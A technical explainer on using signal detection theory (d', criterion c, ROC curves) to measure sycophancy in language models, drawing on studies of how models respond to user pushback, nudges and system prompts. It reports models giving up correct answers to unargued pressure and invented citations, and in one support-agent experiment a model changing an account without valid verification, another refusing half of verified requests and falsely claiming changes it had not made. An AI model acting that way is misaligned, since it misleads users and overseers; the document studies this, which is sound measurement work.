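With one model and two conditions, the regression's only advantage over the formulas is convenience. It is more useful when the test also varies the wording, the order of the answers or the strength of the user's language, because each can have its own term. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) argues for multilevel models, which can also account for some claims attracting more agreement than others. *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) is a step-by-step tutorial.

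A multilevel model that gives each claim its own baseline measures d' against the remaining variation within claims, so its estimate is larger than the one from pooled counts, and the two aren't comparable. If a language model agrees with every true claim, the best-fitting regression coefficient is still infinite unless the tester adds a prior or a penalty.

### What a change in c can mean

A lower c can result from a lower threshold for agreeing or from the user's assertion adding to the model's evidence for every claim. Suppose a model agrees with a claim when its evidence, x, exceeds a threshold, k. If the assertion adds a fixed amount b to the evidence for every claim, the model agrees when x + b > k. Lowering the threshold by b instead gives x > k − b, which is the same condition. The model agrees with the same claims in both cases, so no number of agree or disagree answers can show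 which change occurred.

In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, Witt, Taylor and colleagues write that psychologists have often overlooked this point. They simulated people judging whether lines were long or short under the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrow-like tails make a line look longer or shorter than it is. The simulated people kept their threshold at the midpoint, and the illusion changed only how long the lines appeared. It still changed c and not d'.

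A language model might likewise treat a user's assertion as some evidence that the claim is true, which is often sensible. Or it might judge the claim exactly as before and agree anyway, which is closer to what people mean by sycophancy. Since c would fall by the same amount in both cases, telling them apart takes other evidence, such as Pandey's measurements inside the model.

This equivalence holds only if the push is equal for all claims. If the push varies at random from claim to claim, it widens both distributions and lowers d'. For example, a push that varies as much as the evidence would reduce a d' of 2 to about 1.4. A push that is stronger for false claims than for true ones also lowers d'. So a change of threshold alone can't explain a fall in d', provided the equal-variance model holds and the rates are not near 0 or 1.

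The value of c also includes any preference for one answer word. Dong and colleagues measured how large this effect can be with questions about whether using a tool would be wise in a physical situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room. They scored each question for how much the tool would help, and defined a model's criterion as the score at which it answers "yes" half the time. They also asked reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, and took half the difference between the criteria for the original and reversed questions as the preference for "no".

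Most models seemed reluctant to act. For four of the 16 models tested with reversed questions, nearly all of this reluctance was a preference for answering "no", of 3 to 4 points on a scale from −3 to 3. The other 12 were still reluctant after Dong and colleagues corrected for this preference.

A shift toward one answer can also be a reasonable response to information about how common each answer is. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) had language models judge whether people or AI systems had written German texts, and told them how common each kind was. Models that had only been pretrained adjusted their answers less than this information warranted, while most of the versions later trained as assistants adjusted theirs more than it warranted. Laubrock also notes that bias alone can't push discrimination below chance, so if d' is reliably negative, the model's evidence must tend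 to favor the wrong answer.

### Right and wrong corrections in seven models

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, applied these methods to cases where users dispute a model's answer. They tested seven models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and three sizes of Mistral's Ministral 3. Each model answered about 1,860 questions four times, on subjects such as law, health, science and mathematics. For each model, Basta and colleagues kept only the questions on which all four answers agreed, then selected up to 150 that the model had got right and up to 150 that it had got wrong.

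The user next claimed that a different answer was correct. This claim was false when the model had answered correctly and true when it had answered incorrectly. H is the share of valid corrections the model accepted, and F is the share of its correct answers that it gave up for the user's wrong one. Hedges and partial agreement did not count as acceptance. Counting partial agreement as acceptance instead changed d' by at most 0.09 and c by at most 0.12.

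The user applied one of four kinds of pressure: plain disagreement, a claim of expertise, a citation, or repetition. The wording was the same whether the user was right or wrong, and none of the messages gave an argument. In a neutral control, where the user only asked the model to double-check its answer, the models changed between 0% and 21% of their correct answers and between 3% and 40% of their incorrect ones. Every kind of pressure produced more changes than the control in every model, so rechecking alone cannot explain the results.

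When the user claimed expertise, the models performed as follows:

| Model | F | H | d' (95% interval) | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.07 | 0.61 | 1.75 (1.43 to 2.16) | 0.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 0.05 | 0.56 | 1.72 (1.39 to 2.15) | 0.73 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.84 (0.50 to 1.19) | −0.72 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.75 (0.41 to 1.09) | −0.78 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.99) | −0.97 |
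| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.48 (0.12 to 0.89) | −1.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.23 (−0.40 to 0.91) | −2.00 |

A test that measured only how often models accept valid corrections would have ranked the two GPT-6 models last. They accepted fewer valid corrections than the other models but also far fewer wrong ones, and their discrimination (d') was between 1.5 and 1.8 under all four kinds of pressure. The Ministral models and DeepSeek-V3.2 never reached a d' of 0.9, and their c was always negative, which indicates a bias toward agreeing. The intervals for these four models overlap so much that their order in the table means little.

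Llama 3.3 70B gave way in 96% to 100% of conversations whether or not the user was right, so its d' can't be estimated. Under repetition it accepted every wrong answer and 99.3% of the right ones, which gives a d' of −0.40 (interval −0.74 to −0.01). This is weak evidence that Llama was more likely to accept false claims than true ones, because the two rates differ by less than one percentage point and the interval leaves out any uncertainty about F, which was 1 in every resample. The neutral control is more informative. Llama changed only 4% of its correct answers when asked to double-check, so the pressure caused it to give way.

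Citations had the clearest effect of the four kinds of pressure. The user named a textbook without saying what it contained, so the model had nothing to check. Compared with plain disagreement, citations lowered c in five of the seven models, by 0.23 (GPT-6 Luna) to 0.93 (DeepSeek). They also lowered d' in DeepSeek and all three Ministral models. In the smallest Ministral, d' fell but c did not reliably change, so the citation made the model worse at telling when the user was right without clearly making it more likely to agree overall.

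The fall in d' is more convincing for the Ministral models than for DeepSeek, which was close to the ceiling because it accepted 97% of wrong answers that came with a citation. The cited textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong. A model that recognised the real titles could have used them to tell right answers from wrong ones, which would have raised d'. Recognition therefore can't easily explain why d' fell in four models, but it may have inflated the GPT-6 models' scores.

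Stronger wording made little difference. Models were most likely to give way after the first challenge in 55 of 56 combinations of model, kind of pressure and whether the user was right. When each conversation contained only one challenge, the two GPT-6 models were less likely to give way to more forceful statements, and only Ministral 3 14B was reliably more likely to do so.

The main limitation, which affects any test in which the user disputes the model's answers, is that the true claims come from different, and probably harder, questions than the false ones. The model may accept the true claims because it is less sure of its own answers, not because it recognises the right ones. To check this, the user could also propose a different wrong answer to each question the model got wrong. If the model accepted these as readily as the right answers, d' would mostly reflect doubt about its own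 answers. Basta and colleagues therefore describe d' as a measure of behaviour on these particular questions. They also did not test the equal-variance assumption.

In a second experiment, the models acted as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account's email address only if the system reported that the user had passed verification. Five of the seven, including Llama and DeepSeek, never made the change without valid verification in 960 conversations each, and they carried out at least 98% of verified requests. Llama's tendency to accept any answer to a question therefore didn't extend to breaking this rule. The two experiments aren't fully comparable, because the system's report made the correct decision clear and nothing in the first experiment did.

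The two smaller Ministral models did worse. Ministral 3 3B broke the rule in 58 of 672 conversations, 45 of them after the user claimed authority. Ministral 3 8B refused half of the verified requests, and in another fifth it told the user that it had made the change when it hadn't.

### Instructions mostly move the criterion

To stop models from giving way without good reason, Basta and colleagues wrote an instruction to recheck an answer in response to insistence, status or popularity, but to change it only if an argument or fact held up. They replayed the same conversations with this instruction for three of the models.

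The instruction made GPT-6 Luna less likely to accept users' claims but no better at telling valid corrections from wrong answers. When the user claimed expertise, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 6.7% to 0.7%, but the share of valid corrections it accepted also fell, from 61% to 32%. Its c rose by about 0.8, while its d' did not reliably improve under any kind of pressure and fell by 0.37 under plain disagreement. The instruction barely changed how often Ministral 3 3B gave way.

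Llama's results are harder to interpret. When the user claimed expertise, its acceptance of wrong answers fell from 97% to 11%, and its acceptance of right ones from 99% to 38%. Its d' rose by more than 1 under citations and under repetition, but part of this increase came only from its acceptance rates moving away from the ceiling, where d' means little. A simple warning not to just agree with the user had already lowered these rates somewhat, so it is a fairer baseline. Relative to that baseline, d' improved only under citations, by 0.93.

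Instructions have a similar effect on refusals. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models eight types of system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). Each type had a vague, an explicit and a very explicit version, and the very explicit version also said what to do when unsure. Here a lower c means the model refuses more readily. As the prompts became more explicit, c fell from 0.51 to 0.44 to 0.36, while d' barely changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). The type of prompt affected d' much less, and less consistently, than it affected c. Most of the variation in d' was between models.

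### Helpful and misleading nudges on moral questions

Kim and Flanigan also compared factual questions with moral ones, using nudges that appealed to experts or majority opinion. On factual questions, strong nudges toward the right answer corrected 40.2% of the nine models' mistakes on average, and strong nudges toward the wrong answer overturned 31.8% of their correct answers. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8% and 37.1%, so the models followed nudges about equally often in either direction.

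Kim and Flanigan summarise each model by dividing the rate at which it follows helpful nudges by the rate at which it follows misleading ones. The average ratio was 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones, though three of the nine models had a factual ratio below 1. Unlike d', this ratio rises when a model becomes stricter, even if it discriminates no better. With a d' of 0.5, a model that follows 50% of misleading nudges follows 69% of helpful ones, a ratio of 1.4. If it becomes stricter and follows only 10% of misleading nudges, it follows 22% of helpful ones, a ratio of 2.2. On factual questions, GPT-4o had a higher ratio than Mistral-24B (3.26 versus 2.25) because it was stricter, but the d' calculated from its rates was slightly lower (0.71 versus 0.78).

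Prompts again changed how often models gave way much more than how selectively they did so. On moral questions, asking for brief reasoning before the answer raised the rates of giving way to helpful and misleading nudges to about 51% each. Telling models to judge independently of outside consensus lowered the rates to 17.2% for helpful nudges and 16.3% for misleading ones. On factual questions, the same instruction raised the ratio from 1.59 to 1.95, but the models also became stricter, which could explain some or all of the increase.

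The moral result is weaker evidence about discrimination than the factual one, because it is less clear which answers are right. The moral questions came from ETHICS, a set of short scenarios with labels such as acceptable or wrong, and Kim and Flanigan say they do not treat these labels as moral truth. Before any nudge, the models matched the labels 50.3% of the time on average, about what guessing would produce, and even GPT-4o matched them only 48.6% of the time.

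If a model's own judgments are unrelated to the labels, then "helpful" and "misleading" are nearly arbitrary names for the two directions, and the model would probably follow both about equally. Kim and Flanigan found the same pattern on questions where at least seven of the nine models agreed, so ambiguous scenarios are not the only cause. But agreement among models doesn't make the labels correct. A d' near zero could mean that the models lack moral discernment or that the labels and the two-choice format measure it poorly.

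## ROC curves and confidence ratings

A language model that only agrees or disagrees gives one pair of rates, H and F, in each condition. The equal-variance model has two unknowns, d' and c, so it fits any such pair exactly, and the data can't test its assumption that the variances are equal. The d' values that Basta and colleagues calculated for their seven language models depend on this assumption.

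The assumption of equal spread changes what we would predict for Model A, which agreed with 95% of true claims and 40% of false ones. If the scores of true and false claims are equally spread out, moving A's threshold until it agrees with 17% of false claims leaves it agreeing with 83% of true ones. If the scores of false claims are only 0.6 times as spread out as those of true claims, that 83% becomes 89%. Both assumptions fit A's two observed rates equally well, so the tester needs A's rates at another threshold to find out which is right.

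### Several thresholds from one set of ratings

Graded answers supply the extra thresholds. Suppose a model rates 100 true claims and 100 false ones on a four-step scale:

| Rating | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Surely true | 50 | 20 |
| Probably true | 30 | 30 |
| Probably false | 15 | 30 |
| Surely false | 5 | 20 |

The tester first counts only "surely true" as agreement, then adds "probably true", then "probably false". Each cut-off gives a pair of rates, as if the same model had answered with a strict, a moderate and a lenient threshold:

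| What counts as agreeing | F | H | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surely true | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Probably true or higher | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Probably false or higher | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 | −1.24 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots H against F at each cut-off and joins the points to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the model couldn't tell true claims from false ones, H would equal F at every cut-off and the points would lie on the diagonal. Better discrimination bends the curve toward the top left corner. A more lenient threshold moves the model along the curve toward the top right, without changing the curve.

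The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes discrimination in one number. To calculate it, the tester multiplies the difference in F between each pair of neighbouring points by the average of their hit rates, then adds the products. Here the four products are 0.050, 0.195, 0.2625 and 0.195, which total about 0.70. This trapezoid method slightly underestimates the area because it joins the points with straight lines. A smooth equal-variance curve with a d' of 0.84 has an area of 0.72.

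The AUC is also the chance that a random true claim gets a higher rating than a random false one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination, and it requires no assumption about the shape of the two rating distributions. With 100 claims of each kind, the 95% interval for this example runs from about 0.63 to 0.77.

The AUC does not measure agreement bias, because a model can operate at any point on a given curve. To measure the bias, the tester needs c at the cut-off where the model switches from disagreeing to agreeing. In this example that is the second cut-off, where c is −0.42, so the model leans toward agreement.

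### When the two distributions have different spreads

Several points make it possible to test the equal-variance assumption. Let the scores of false claims have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let those of true claims have a mean of m and a standard deviation of σ. At a threshold k, z(F) is −k and z(H) is (m − k)/σ. Combining the two gives:

z(H) = m/σ + z(F)/σ

If both distributions are normal, plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line, called the z-ROC. Its slope, s, is 1/σ, the spread of scores for false claims divided by the spread for true claims. A slope of 1 means the spreads are equal, and a slope below 1 means the scores for true claims vary more.

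In the example, the three points are (−0.84, 0), (0, 0.84) and (0.84, 1.64). The slope is 1.00 between the first two and 0.95 between the last two, so the equal-variance model fits well. The test is fairly weak, though, because with 100 claims of each kind, the 95% interval for the slope between the outer points runs from about 0.65 to 1.3.

If the slope is not 1, d' changes whenever the threshold does. The usual replacement is d_a, which divides the distance between the two means by an average of the two spreads (the square root of the mean of their squares):

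d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s·z(F))

When s is 1, d_a equals d'. For model A, with a slope of 0.6, d_a is 2.18 rather than 1.90. Cacioli multiplies z(H) by s in the formula instead, which would be correct only if s were the spread of the signal divided by that of the noise.

Unequal spreads can make a pure change of threshold look like a loss of discrimination. In the earlier regression example, d' fell by 0.51 when the user asserted the claims. A change of threshold alone would account for 0.20 of that fall if the slope were 0.8, and 0.48 if it were 0.52. A tester who wants to show that users' opinions make a model worse at judging claims should therefore collect ratings in both conditions and compare the two curves.

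An AUC below 0.5, like a negative d', means that false claims tend to get higher scores than true ones, which bias alone can't cause. If the scale isn't reversed, the model is probably relying on misleading cues. This could happen if the false claims were popular misconceptions and the true ones were obscure.

### Where the scores come from

The simplest way to get a confidence rating is to ask the model for one, such as "probably true" or a number from 0 to 100. This works with any model and records what a user would see. But a model may use only a few steps of the scale, which leaves few points on the ROC curve, and the result can depend on how the tester asks.

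A pilot study by Laubrock shows how much stated ratings can add to yes-or-no answers. Four commercial models judged whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI, using five versions of the prompt, and gave a confidence rating each time. The AI messages were the work of two of these models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. With any prompt, each of the four models called at most 16% of the AI messages AI, so by their answers alone all four looked almost equally bad. Their ratings were very different:

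| Model | AUC across the five prompts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.20 to 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.53 to 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.63 to 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.69 to 0.90 |

Opus 4.6 could often tell the two kinds of message apart, but it answered "AI" only when the evidence was very strong. GPT-5.4-mini tended to rate human messages as more likely to be AI-written than the AI messages. In a later experiment on open-weight models, Laubrock found a possible reason for such reversals. Most of the models trained as assistants treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI writing, although the AI messages in this collection used more verbs than the human ones.

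A second source is the log-odds of the answer, the logarithm of the probability of "true" divided by the probability of "false". It gives a fine-grained score even when the answer never varies. In 23 of 36 conditions of Laubrock's main experiment, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so a hit rate and a false-alarm rate would have been nearly uninformative, but the texts could still be ranked by their log-odds.

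Laubrock took several precautions that would also suit a test of user claims. He added up the probabilities of different spellings of each answer, averaged the log-odds over both orders of the answer options, and excluded a condition from the main comparisons if the two answers' combined probability was below 30%. However, many commercial services don't reveal these probabilities.

The score should come from the answer word rather than the claim itself, because comparing how probable the model finds "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as text partly measures how natural the wording is. Cacioli compared the probability of correct answers with that of the models' own wrong answers. In most conditions the wrong answers were more probable, and d_a was about 0. When the same correct answers were compared with randomly chosen wrong answers, d_a was 1.7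 to 3.4.

The third source is repeated sampling. The tester asks about each claim 20 times, for example, and uses the share of "true" answers as the score. This needs no access to probabilities, but it takes 20 times as many queries and often can't separate claims near the same end of the scale. Suppose the chance of answering "true" is 97% for one claim and 99.9% for another. All 20 answers will be "true" 54% of the time for the first and 98% of the time for the second, so both claims will often get the same score even though their log-odds, 3.5 and 6.9, are far apart.

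Repeated sampling has an advantage over using the log-odds of the answer word when models reason at length before they answer. The reasoning has usually determined the answer by the time the model gives it, so the log-odds reflect only one line of reasoning. Repeated sampling also measures how often the reasoning reaches a different conclusion.

There is little direct evidence on which source of confidence ratings is best. Cacioli cites a finding by Steyvers and colleagues (2025) that the probabilities a model assigned to its words separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than its stated confidence did. That result concerns a model's confidence in its own answers, not its rating of a user's claim.

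### Rating a claim and rating one's own answer

Psychologists call a judgment about the world type 1 and a judgment about one's own answer type 2. A model gives a type 1 rating when asked "How likely is it that Sydney is the capital of Australia?", and the ROC curve from such ratings shows how well it separates true claims from false ones. It gives a type 2 rating when asked "How confident are you that your answer is right?", and the ROC curve from those ratings shows how well it separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

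Type 1 and type 2 AUCs can be quite different for the same data. In the four-step example, suppose that the model agrees with the claims it rates "probably true" or higher, and that "surely" means high confidence. Of the 200 claims, it then judges 130 correctly and 70 incorrectly. It has high confidence in 70 of the correct answers (54%) and 25 of the incorrect ones (36%). These type 2 rates give a type 2 AUC of 0.59, compared with a type 1 AUC of 0.70.

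The criterion also has a different meaning in a type 2 analysis, where a lenient criterion means that the model is readily confident rather than quick to agree. To measure agreement bias, the tester needs type 1 ratings, but can construct them from an answer and its confidence. For example, "false, 90% sure" becomes a truth rating of 10%.

Cacioli's study, the most detailed ROC analysis of language models so far, used type 2 evidence. Three small models (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the Llama-3-8B base model and Mistral-7B-Instruct) each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures (settings that control how random a model's word choice is), for a total of 168,000 trials. The ROC curves showed how well the average log-probability of the words in an answer separated correct answers from incorrect ones. Cacioli calls these curves "pseudo type-1", but the study had no user claims for the models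 to accept or reject.

The z-ROC slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature. It ranged from 0.52 to 0.87, with the lowest values in the two models trained to follow instructions. The slope is typically about 0.80 in studies of human recognition memory. Cacioli suggests that correct answers vary more because some are learned very well and others only barely, whereas wrong answers are mostly guesses of moderate probability.

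The slopes are less certain than their consistency suggests. Cacioli also estimated the ratio of the spreads by fitting an unequal-variance model, which should give about the same number as the slope. Both were 0.57 for Mistral on one set of questions, but for the base model the slope was 0.78 and the fitted ratio was 1.17, which would mean that the wrong answers varied more. He takes such gaps as a sign that the scores are not quite normally distributed. The study is a good reason to check for unequal spreads, but its slopes should not be used to correct d' in a test of user claims.

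### Forced choice between a true claim and a false one

Another way to check discrimination is to show the model both members of a pair, such as the claims about Canberra and Sydney, and ask which is true. A general readiness to agree doesn't affect the choice, because it favours both claims equally. The model picks the claim with the higher score, so its share of correct choices should equal the AUC from ratings, whatever the shape of the score distributions. A model with an AUC of 0.72 should be right on about 72% of pairs.

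This equality holds for claims drawn at random. Matched pairs are usually easier because both claims share a topic and a level of obscurity, so differences in these no longer add noise to the comparison. For example, if d' is 1 and the scores within pairs have a correlation of 0.5, the model will choose correctly 84% of the time, although its AUC is only 0.76. It is fairer to compare accuracy on matched pairs with the share of those pairs in which the true claim got the higher rating.

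Forced choice doesn't remove every bias. A model may prefer whichever claim comes first, so the tester should show each pair in both orders. If the user says which claim they believe, the model can also defer by choosing it, so the user should back the true claim in half of the trials and the false one in the rest.

Cacioli included a forced-choice test with four possible answers to each of 2,000 questions. The table compares it with the results from log-probabilities on the same collection of questions, TriviaQA, at a temperature of 1:

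| Model | AUC | d_a | Correct in four-way choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B base | 0.836 | 1.45 | 80.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.773 | 1.39 | 97.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.713 | 1.97 | 94.5% |

A different model ranks first on each measure, partly because forced choice tests whether a model recognises the right answer, while the other two columns show whether the probability of its own answer indicates that the answer is right. The base model may also have had trouble with the multiple-choice format.

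The disagreement between AUC and d_a is harder to justify, because both describe the same curve. If the distributions are normal, Mistral's AUC of 0.713 corresponds to a d_a of about 0.8, far below its reported 1.97. Cacioli found that Mistral's d_a depended heavily on how he grouped the scores into bins, while its AUC hardly did. The AUC is therefore safer to rely on, and it contradicts his conclusion that Mistral discriminates better than Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

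### Moving the threshold on purpose

A tester could also trace an ROC curve without ratings by making the model stricter or more lenient and recording a new pair of rates each time. In experiments with people, psychologists do this by changing the rewards for each kind of answer. The method works only if the change moves the threshold without affecting discrimination.

Temperature fails this test because raising it increased both c and the AUC. Cacioli had expected it to act like a change in rewards, moving c but not the AUC. Between temperatures of 0.1 and 2.0, the AUC increased by 0.071 to 0.146, depending on the model and the questions, and c rose from about −2.9 to as high as −1.4. The models did not become more knowledgeable, and the base model's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 59.2% to 33.6%.

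This is because temperature changes the answers as well as the model's confidence in them. At a high temperature, a model often picks improbable words, and the resulting wrong answers are probably easy to spot by their low probability. The change in c is also hard to interpret, because Cacioli used the same bin edges at every temperature, so a general rise or fall in the log-probabilities would count as a shift in the criterion.

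In a test with fixed user claims, temperature would fail for a different reason, which is that raising it makes the answers more random rather than more lenient. Suppose a model can only answer "true" or "false", and its log-odds of answering "true" are 2 for one claim and −2 for another. At a temperature of 1, it answers "true" 88% of the time for the first claim and 12% for the second. At a temperature of 2, the figures are 73% and 27%.

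Instructions are not a reliably better way to shift c. Cacioli told the two instruction-trained models to answer liberally or cautiously, and found no graded shift in c. The cautious prompt led the models to refuse 8.0% to 10.6% of questions and lowered d_a by 0.11 to 0.25. Gupta and Tanwisuth's system prompts, by contrast, moved c with hardly any change in d'. Because prompts differ in these effects, a tester needs to check each new one.

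Laubrock tested two other ways of moving the threshold. He told the open-weight models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI, then asked them who had written each text. He also varied the order of the answer options. The question here is whether the stated percentage moved c without changing d', not how far it should move a judge.

Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion (c) toward "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, and the average change in c across all 72 was 1.19. In the other 24, the model gave the same answer to nearly every text whatever the stated share, so c could not change. Discrimination (d') changed by only 0.14 on average, with no consistent direction. Swapping the answer options changed c by 0.78 on average and d' by 0.16. One model, OLMo 2, called 89% of the short chat messages AI with the options in one order and none of them with the other.

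Discrimination was not perfectly stable, since d' changed by a statistically reliable amount in 28 of the 72 comparisons. The cleanest evidence comes from the 14 comparisons in which the answers varied enough for the criterion, c, to move freely. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14, and d' in only three. Signal detection theory therefore describes these models reasonably well, but a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 in d' between two prompts may come from the wording alone. For this reason, Laubrock averaged d' over both answer orders and compared versions of a model only on identical prompts.

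### A precedent from games against fake news

Research on misinformation shows how ROC analysis can overturn a conclusion based only on ratings of false claims. In the online game *Bad News*, players pose as producers of fake news and learn six common techniques, such as impersonation and conspiracy theories. The game is meant to work like a vaccine, exposing people to a weak dose of misinformation to protect them from it later. In early studies, players rated fake headlines as less reliable after the game than before, and researchers concluded that the players had become better at spotting misinformation.

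Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game about COVID-19, *Go Viral!*. Some of the original papers had left the ratings of true headlines out of their main analysis or not reported them at all. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham treated each step of the seven-point rating scale as a cut-off and calculated an AUC for each person. They measured bias with B″D, which runs from −1 to 1 and, like c, is higher for people who are less willing to call things true:

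B″D = ((1 − H)(1 − F) − HF) / ((1 − H)(1 − F) + HF)

Two of the studies, by Basol and colleagues (2020) and Maertens and colleagues (2021), had control groups who played the puzzle game Tetris:

| Study and game | AUC before | AUC after | B″D before | B″D after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basol and colleagues, *Bad News* | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Basol and colleagues, Tetris | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
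| Maertens and colleagues, first experiment, *Bad News* | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.16 | 0.14 |
| Maertens and colleagues, first experiment, Tetris | 0.87 | 0.86 | −0.21 | −0.14 |

The game *Bad News* made players more sceptical of all headlines, including true ones, without reliably improving discrimination. The largest study, with 13,564 players, found a small rise in AUC, from 0.88 to 0.91. But it used only two true headlines, both about well-known events, and players rated them close to the top of the scale before the game. Those ratings had little room to move, so the game's effect on true news was hard to detect.

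*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results from independent experiments, in which four teams of students tested 353 people with 24 false posts and 8 true ones. Playing the game lowered belief in false posts by 0.58 standard deviations and in true posts by 0.51, and it had no detectable effect on the AUC.

A study of 1,002 people in India had looked like an exception, with a moderate improvement in discrimination. Everyone in it saw the same set of headlines before the game and the same second set afterwards, so the second set may have been easier to judge. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, gave the same headlines to 150 people of Indian nationality but swapped the two sets for about half of them. The AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, and overall there was no reliable increase in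 scepticism either.

Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), who include the game's developers, responded in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* by adding exercises that told players whether their ratings were right. The exercises improved discrimination, mainly because players became better at recognising real news. Seabrooke and colleagues consider the gains in discrimination negligible. In the three *Bad News* surveys they list, the gains were between 0.06 and 0.19 standard deviations.

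The other response was a much larger reanalysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) pooled data from 33 experiments, with 37,025 participants in total, and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more sceptical overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds this result persuasive but notes that all the data came from the research group's own studies. If the fake headlines in those studies shared some unrealistic sign of being false, people could learn to spot it without becoming better at judging real news.

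*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint meta-analysis of 30 experiments, found the opposite: inoculation made people stricter but no better at telling true from false. However, its supplement lists only 2,711 of 30,530 people as having received inoculation alone. The meta-analysis also reduced graded ratings to two categories and, on scales with an odd number of steps, treated the middle rating as missing, which discarded much of the information that an ROC curve uses.

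The evidence is therefore against a large improvement in discrimination from the original games, but the independent experiments were too small to rule out a slight one. Seabrooke and colleagues, for instance, planned theirs to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Many of the studies also used only a handful of true headlines, so their hit rates depended heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

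## What accuracy, F1 and flip rates leave out

Benchmarks usually summarise a model's answers with accuracy, F1 or a flip rate rather than d' and c. All three scores depend on the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the mix of questions, but no single score is enough to recover the two rates. A poor score therefore doesn't show whether the model discriminates badly or leans toward one answer.

### Accuracy and F1 in terms of H and F

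Let p be the base rate, the share of claims in the test that are true. If "true" is the positive class, then:

accuracy = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F)

precision = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

recall = H

F1 = 2pH / (p + pH + (1 − p)F)

Accuracy is the share of all claims that the model judges correctly. Precision is the share of the claims it accepts that are true, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The table shows these scores for a model with a d' of 1 at three thresholds, when half the claims are true:

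| c | H | F | Accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.52 |

Accuracy is 0.64 both for the model that accepts 62% of false claims and for the one that rejects 62% of true claims. A bias toward either accepting or rejecting claims lowers accuracy, so accuracy doesn't show which bias a model has.

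Real models can lean this far in opposite directions. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested whether models could tell AI-generated portraits from photographs. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 96.2% of the AI portraits but only 31.8% of the photographs. Llama 4 Maverick recognised 98.5% of the photographs but, judging by its reported bias, only about 18% of the AI portraits. If the test had equal numbers of each, their accuracies would be 64% and 58%. With AI images as the signal, c was −1.10 for Opus 4.8 and 1.45 for Maverick, but d' calculated from their rates is a little over 1 for both.

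### Why agreeing more can raise F1

F1 depends on the direction of the lean, and it favours agreement. Its formula leaves out correct rejections, so a model gets no direct credit for disagreeing with a false claim. In the table, F1 is higher at c = −0.8 than at c = 0, although accuracy is lower. If the tester made "false" the positive class, the F1 scores of 0.72 and 0.52 would swap.

F1 can rank a worse judge above a better one. A model with a d' of 0.5 and a c of −1 agrees with 89% of true claims and 77% of false ones, which gives an F1 of 0.670 when half the claims are true. A model with a d' of 1 and a c of 0.3 agrees with 58% of true claims and 21% of false ones, which gives an F1 of 0.647. The first model's accuracy is 56% and the second's is 68%. Even a model that agreed with every claim would have an F1 of 0.667, higher than the better judge's.

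Accuracy has a similar problem when most of the claims are true. If 80% are, a model that agrees with everything has an accuracy of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.89. A model with a d' of 1 and a c of 0 has an accuracy of only 0.69 and an F1 of 0.78.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a classifier with no information gets its highest expected F1 by labelling everything positive, whatever the base rate. Suppose a share p of claims are true, and a model that is guessing agrees with a share q of both the true and the false ones. Its expected precision is p, because the claims it accepts are true as often as claims in general, and its recall is q. Agreeing more often therefore raises recall without lowering expected precision, and F1, which is 2pq/(p + q), is highest when the model agrees with every claim (q = 1).

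Lipton and colleagues also found the rule that maximises F1 for a model that does have information. Suppose its probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of the claims it rates as 70% likely are true. It should then agree with every claim whose probability is at least half of the best F1 it can achieve. Since F1 can't exceed 1, this cut-off is never above 50%, and it is usually well below.

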